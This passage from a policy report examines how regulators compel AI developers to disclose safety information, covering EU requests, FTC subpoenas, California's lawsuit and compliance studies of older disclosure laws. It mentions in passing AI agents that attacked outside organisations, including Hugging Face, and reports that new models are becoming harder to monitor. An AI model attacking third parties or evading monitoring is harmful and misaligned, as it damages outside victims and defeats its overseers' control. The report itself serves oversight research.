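The Commission hasn't published the full list of recipients, and the public reports don't show how many answered on time or in full. Those figures would be the best evidence yet on how AI developers respond when compelled, because the AI Office approached more companies than any questionnaire covered in this report did.

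The EU AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

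By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The further questions might mean that the earlier answers were incomplete, or just that they raised new issues. Neither company's answers are public.

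The Commission also has stronger measures. Its spokesman said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). An open letter that Uuk describes called on EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines. It also urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as their evaluation results, because the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

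#### Do the powers reach unreleased models?

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released.

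*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This is hard to reconcile with the definition if the developer never intends to sell the model. But OpenAI also sells other models in the EU, and the Commission can ask how it manages their risks. The answers may well reveal something about its internal testing. The gap matters most if the Commission wants to test the unreleased model itself.

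#### The American subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It used its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it didn't need an AI law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

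Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models. The public doesn't know what either company has handed over.

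The FTC can subpoena memos and messages that no publication duty covers, including those showing who saw a test result before a release. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, which takes time. The investigation must also concern possible consumer harm or deception. A false public claim about safety would fit that requirement well, but a dangerous internal experiment the company never described to customers might not.

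#### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The suit shows that an incident can lead to legal action even if it falls outside a reporting law.

A lawsuit usually leads to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. California could seek the transcripts and internal records that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded, such as those from outside the agreed dates. OpenAI can object that a demand is too broad or ask the judge to keep material secret. If the two sides settle early, much of the evidence may never become public. Three weeks after the filing, it was too soon to expect much from discovery.

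### Whether companies obey disclosure laws

There is little evidence of how AI developers respond to these new duties, but researchers have measured compliance with two older disclosure laws and found it disappointing in both cases.

#### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 percent).

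These figures aren't compliance rates, because some of the 391 employers may not have used a tool the law covers. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

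This discretion also favours selective sharing. An employer whose audit shows bias can conclude that the law doesn't apply because a human makes the real decision, and publish nothing. It then looks the same as an employer that never used the software.

Enforcement did little to correct this. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 for each repeat violation, and the city has relied largely on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

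#### Clinical trials

US law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to report results on a public registry within a year of completion. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due.

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 41% |
| Reported late | 964 | 23% |
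| Not reported when the researchers checked | 1,523 | 36% |

Trial sponsors had less discretion than New York's employers to decide whether the law covered them, because the registry records most of the facts that determine coverage. Sponsors also have to register a trial around the time it starts, so a missing result is visible. DeVito and colleagues could therefore calculate a true compliance rate, which Wright and colleagues couldn't do.

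However, visibility wasn't enough. The government could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had not yet fined anyone when the study appeared. Industry sponsors complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because they have staff for regulatory paperwork and need the same regulator to approve their products.

The 64 percent that eventually reported far exceeds the 7 percent of scientists who sent their data when Gabelica and colleagues asked. The comparison is rough because a summary of results is much easier to supply than raw data, but it suggests that even a poorly enforced duty can lead to more disclosure than a promise to share on request.

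AI regulators have an easier job in one respect, because they can check a few dozen developers individually. But none of the AI laws in the table requires developers to register an evaluation before running it, so a regulator can see that a transparency report is missing but not that a developer ran ten tests and reported only one.

### Objections to mandatory sharing

Direct cost is a weak objection for the companies these laws cover. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit is about 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois counts as large. Staff time is a stronger objection, because several regulators may put similar questions to the same few safety employees. Illinois reduces this duplication by letting developers comply through an equivalent federal law, if the state designates one. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated liaison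 at each company for embedded assessments, and both would also help with mandatory audits.

Leaks are a more serious concern, because every additional copy of a sensitive file is another target for attackers. Developers can refuse to share data with a voluntary evaluator that has poor security, but they can't refuse a regulator for that reason. Illinois limits this risk by keeping unredacted audit reports from its officials, who therefore can't check the redactions. The federal bill accepts more risk in return for better oversight. Kolt and colleagues propose that commercially sensitive details of training go only to government, while information about risks also goes to other developers and independent experts. They say a government recipient must, among other things, be able to protect sensitive information.

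Developers can also meet a mandate's formal requirements without serving its purpose. Illinois will fine developers that break their own safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Many frameworks are already vague, and cautious lawyers would make them vaguer. Developers must publish a reason within 30 days when they materially change a framework, but this won't stop them from writing a vague one initially. The federal bill's approach is better because officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks and verifiers would judge whether safeguards are adequate.

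The last objection is that compulsion makes developers less candid. An engineer may explain a problem freely to a visiting evaluator but hand a regulator's letter to the legal department. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. Staff who expect subpoenas may also write down fewer of their doubts, which would leave later auditors less to read.

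So far there is little sign that legal demands for data have stopped companies from sharing it voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both hosted outside evaluators in October, while the EU and the FTC were demanding information from them. Two companies over a few months are too little evidence for a general conclusion, but they show that voluntary sharing can continue alongside legal demands. Lawmakers can also help companies stay candid by keeping incident reports confidential and excusing honest mistakes, as Illinois does. Separating the officials who test models from those who impose fines would also help.

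### Which failures each duty would fix

| Duty | Would largely fix | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Missing or late system cards | Raw results, discarded runs and vague summaries |
| Report incidents | Silence about the most serious harm | Near misses and break-ins without injuries, under the state definitions; transcripts |
| Admit an auditor | Refusal to allow any review; silent exits | Lenient auditors; narrow scope; excessive redaction |
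| Answer information requests | Non-response, refusal and open-ended delay | Records the regulator doesn't know to ask for; the public's lack of access |

These are forecasts for well-enforced duties, and the record on hiring tools and clinical trials shows what happens without enforcement.

A duty to publish an audit report every year would deal with silent exits better than any other duty, because a missing report would be obvious. In Illinois, though, a developer could still replace an auditor whose conclusions it disliked.

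Selective sharing is the hardest failure to fix by law, because a fine for incomplete answers deters it only if someone might discover the omission. Regulators should therefore demand and check the full list of evaluation runs before asking for results. They can also learn of omissions from employees. Illinois protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and the AI Office has set up a whistleblower channel.

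None of these laws would have given the British institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. American audit rules don't give foreign governments access, and the EU's powers belong to the Commission. An auditor without legal powers can still help an authority that has them. The AI Office accepts complaints, and a useful one would include the dates of the auditor's unanswered requests, the exact claim in doubt and the name of the record that would settle it.
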